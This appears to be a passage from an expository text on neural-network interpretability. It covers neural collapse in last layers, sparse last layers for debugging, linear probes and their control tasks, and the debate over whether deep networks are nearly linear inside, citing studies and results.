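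Under some conditions, the last layer's weights become very simple. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of image network on seven datasets, and kept going after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. They observed four changes, which they call neural collapse:

1. The features of all training images in a class converge to the class average.
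2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and equally far apart. With ten classes, each pair ends up at an angle of about 96 degrees.
3. The row of weights for each class becomes proportional to that class's average.
4. The network chooses the class whose average is nearest.

The third and fourth changes follow from the first two. Once all the images of a class have the same features, the last layer has only one point per class to separate, and these points are arranged symmetrically. Gradient descent on fixed separable features approaches the maximum-margin weights, and Papyan and colleagues prove that, for points arranged this way, those weights are proportional to the class averages.

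When the last layer has fully collapsed, features no longer vary within a class, at least on the training images, so no feature can get a large weight by cancelling noise. This removes one problem with reading weights, but it also makes the weights almost uninformative. Any two fully collapsed ten-class networks have the same last-layer weights, apart from a rotation or reflection and a change of scale. The row for "cat" is as far from the row for "dog" as from the row for "truck", and whatever the network has learned about cats is in the hidden layers.

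Researchers disagree about how common full collapse is. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) prove that the best possible weights for two common kinds of network are close to collapsed, and closer in deeper networks. Training may not find these weights. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) report that standard training rarely reaches full collapse. One reason is that training can lower the loss without improving the arrangement of the classes. For example, if a network halves its last-layer weights and doubles its features, the logits stay the same but the penalty on those weights falls. When Koromilas and colleagues fixed the lengths of both the weights and the features, their networks scored at least 95 percent on measures of collapse.

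Full collapse also depends on the optimizer, because it requires each feature's weights to sum to zero across the classes. Under gradient descent, cross-entropy never changes this sum, because the errors cancel, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, so the changes may not cancel. With ten classes, a step may raise one weight and lower the other nine, which lowers the sum by eight times the step size. Adam behaves similarly, but it adds weight decay to the derivative before rescaling, so the decay can eventually reverse the shift. AdamW, a popular variant, applies the decay separately.

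In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared optimizers in over 3,900 training runs, mostly on small image datasets. In the best run for each optimizer, the mismatch between the weights and the class averages fell by 91 percent with gradient descent, 88 percent with Adam and 65 percent with AdamW. Switching gradually from AdamW to Adam made neural collapse stronger but barely changed accuracy on new images.

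Collapse is also weaker on harder data. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) measures the ratio of the spread of features within a class to the length of the class average. The ratio was 0.00075 on MNIST and 0.33 on ImageNet.

Language models are harder still, because each possible next token is a class. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained small models on children's stories with a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens and at most 1,024 features. With so few features, the average feature vectors for all those tokens can't be equally far apart. In larger models, the features for each next token were closer together and the averages were more evenly spread, but each token's row of weights didn't align better with its average.

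Collapse is also an unreliable sign of a good network. In the experiments by Papyan and colleagues, continued training raised test accuracy in 18 of 21 cases but lowered it by 2.7 percentage points for one ImageNet network. The median change over all 21 cases was a gain of 0.35 points. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that collapse on training images didn't carry over to test images, and that in several settings more collapse was associated with worse test results. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) reports networks that did well on new data even when the training procedure suppressed collapse. Collapse seems to be a tendency of long training on easy, balanced datasets, so it is unsafe to assume collapse has occurred when reading an arbitrary last layer.

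When collapse does occur, it can erase information that the features contained earlier. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers to name combinations of two colours and four shapes. Each combination was a separate class, so nothing in the labels linked red circles to red squares. After 30 passes through the data, combinations that shared a colour or shape still had similar features. After 10,000 passes, this similarity had weakened in the largest model, and the distances between classes were more nearly equal.

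### Making the last layer sparse

A last layer with two million weights is too big to read even if each feature has a clear meaning. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the hidden layers of trained networks and replaced the last layer with one that uses far fewer features. They put all the features on the same scale and trained the new layer with an elastic net, which mixes the L2 and L1 penalties:

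*λ* × [(1 − *α*)/2 × sum of squared weights + *α* × sum of absolute weights].

A larger *λ* sets more weights to exactly zero. Wong and colleagues trained layers with a range of *λ* values and chose the sparsest one whose validation accuracy was within 5 percent of the best. For ImageNet, the chosen layer used 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048.

The table compares the original dense layers with the sparse ones. It also gives the accuracy when each layer could use only the features with the largest weights, ten per class for images and five for text. Guessing would give about 50 percent accuracy on the two text tasks.

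| task | dense | sparse | dense, largest weights only | sparse, largest weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos | 74.0% | 72.2% | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| photos of ten kinds of place | 83.3% | 77.4% | 83.6% | 77.4% |
| positive or negative reviews | 91.5% | 90.4% | 53.1% | 90.4% |
| toxic comments | 83.3% | 82.5% | 55.4% | 82.3% |

Sparsity usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points, but by about six on the photos of places. The largest weights of the dense layers are a poor summary of what those layers do. On reviews, the dense layer did little better than guessing when it used only the five features with the largest weights, and it still reached 91.3 percent accuracy without them.

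Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could use the weights. They showed online workers five features of an unnamed class, each with its weight and pictures of what activates it. The workers had to pick which of three photographs the model would give the highest probability of belonging to the class. They were right 63 percent of the time with the sparse layer and 36 percent with the dense one, where guessing would give 33 percent. This result is stronger than those of the apartment experiments, but the experiment tested only whether people can predict the model's output, not whether they make better decisions with it.

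The sparse layers also helped to find faults in the models. One language model had been retrained to stop treating words for religions and nationalities as signs of toxic comments, but its sparse layer treated them as strong evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments changed the answer to "not toxic" 74 percent of the time. The same addition worked on the original model 62 percent of the time, so the fault was not just a product of the new layer. On ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected over 30 percent of the sparse layer's errors.

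Interpreting the weights depends on how well people understand the features. Wong and colleagues interpreted the features with word clouds and synthetic images. For ordinary image networks, the synthetic images are often hard to make out, so the main examples come from networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their input. The features of these networks tend to look more familiar. Descriptions of the features are still guesses, even though the weights are exact.

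### Linear probes

Researchers can also attach a linear classifier, which Alain and Bengio called a probe, to any other layer. The probe takes a hidden layer's outputs as its features and learns from labelled examples, while the network stays unchanged. Because the probe's loss is convex, a bad result can't be due to a bad local minimum.

On ImageNet, linear probes on ResNet-50 had an error rate of 99 percent on the raw input, 94 percent after the first block of layers and 31 percent after the last, with an almost unbroken decline in between. Later layers put information about the class in a form that a weighted sum can use, although they can't contain more of it than the image does. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same image file printed as a long list of codes. The list contains at least as much information, but a person couldn't quickly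 recognize the lion from it.

A linear probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. In an untrained MNIST network with random weights, the probes' error rate fell from 8 to 2 percent across the layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. Suppose we add a third hidden unit to network A that copies *x*₁, and give it an outgoing weight of zero. A probe could then read *x*₁ perfectly from the hidden layer, but deleting the unit wouldn't change any of the network's answers. Kriegeskorte and Douglas make the same point about brain recordings, where a linear classifier can reveal what information is present but not how the brain computes it. They also warn that a classifier may merely recognise particular pictures. To show that a brain region represents cats and dogs as categories, researchers have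 to test the classifier on cats and dogs it has not seen.

A failed probe is just as easy to misread. A layer that encodes the positions of two switches contains enough information to compute their XOR, but a linear probe trained on balanced examples to predict the XOR would do no better than chance.

### Control tasks

With enough training data, a probe may learn the task on its own instead of revealing what the network's features encode. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label words by part of speech, using features from ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can get these labels right only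 by recognising the word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| probe | real labels | random labels | selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer was no better at grammar than the linear probe but much better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may simply be because it makes the word easier to identify.

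Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same label in the control task, so the task rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe got 74.5 percent of the random labels right, which made it look like the least selective of those tested, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the network's representations can help a probe learn even random labels, because memorising them is easy if a layer identifies each word clearly.

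Researchers still use the check. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to grammar, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether a probe used the intended property or a misleading shortcut. Probes are also used well beyond grammar. *LPASS* (2025) uses them to help find security flaws in code, and it mentions work on hallucinations and on language models' tendency to flatter users.

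*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of two language models as they reasoned in writing, to predict whether inserting a given state into another run would succeed. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. This is good evidence that the real probes detected more than position. The labels also came from interventions on the models, which ties the result more closely to the models' behaviour than labels for nouns and verbs would.

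Training a probe is sometimes unnecessary. Supervised contrastive learning trains a network by pulling together the features of images in the same class, and engineers then usually train a linear classifier on those features. Koromilas and colleagues found that using the average features of each class as the classifier's weights was as accurate as training it, and saved hours. They argue that training the classifier is harmful because its unrestricted weights and biases undo the orderly arrangement of classes that the network learned.

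### Are deep networks nearly linear inside?

Probes work so often that some researchers suspect a general rule. The essay *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* proposes that networks represent most concepts as directions in the space of a layer's outputs. If so, adding more of a concept's direction would strengthen the concept, and a weighted sum of the layer's outputs would detect it. The essay also says that a network's output is clearly not a linear function of its input.

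The evidence is varied but indirect. In some image generators, moving along one direction adds sunglasses to a face. Engineers can often remove a concept from a model by erasing a few directions, and can combine separately trained changes to a model's weights by adding them. A reply to the essay suggests that superposition favors linear codes, because it makes concepts in a layer interfere with each other, and this interference would affect a strongly nonlinear code unpredictably.

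Other replies cite research in which nonlinear methods could recover a concept after researchers had tried to erase it, so at least part of the code was not linear. According to one reply, the direction for a concept also drifts from layer to layer, and directions 15 layers apart have a cosine similarity below 0.5, so a probe trained on one layer may fail on another. The most serious objection is that researchers mostly use linear tools and would miss whatever those tools can't find. The essay lists this possibility too. Its author estimates that features are about 90 percent linear, but describes that estimate as completely uncalibrated.

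One critic proposed testing the claim by checking whether doubling a network's input doubles its output, and whether the output for the sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs. Network B shows that these checks would test a different claim. Doubling its input always doubles its output, but it outputs 1 for (1, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and 0 for their sum, (1, 1), so it fails the second check. Its hidden features are still fully linear in the essay's sense, with one direction for "only the first input is on" and another for "only the second input is on".

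If the essay is right, probes and edits should work well within a layer, but the weights between layers would still be hard to read because ReLUs turn one layer's directions into the next layer's.
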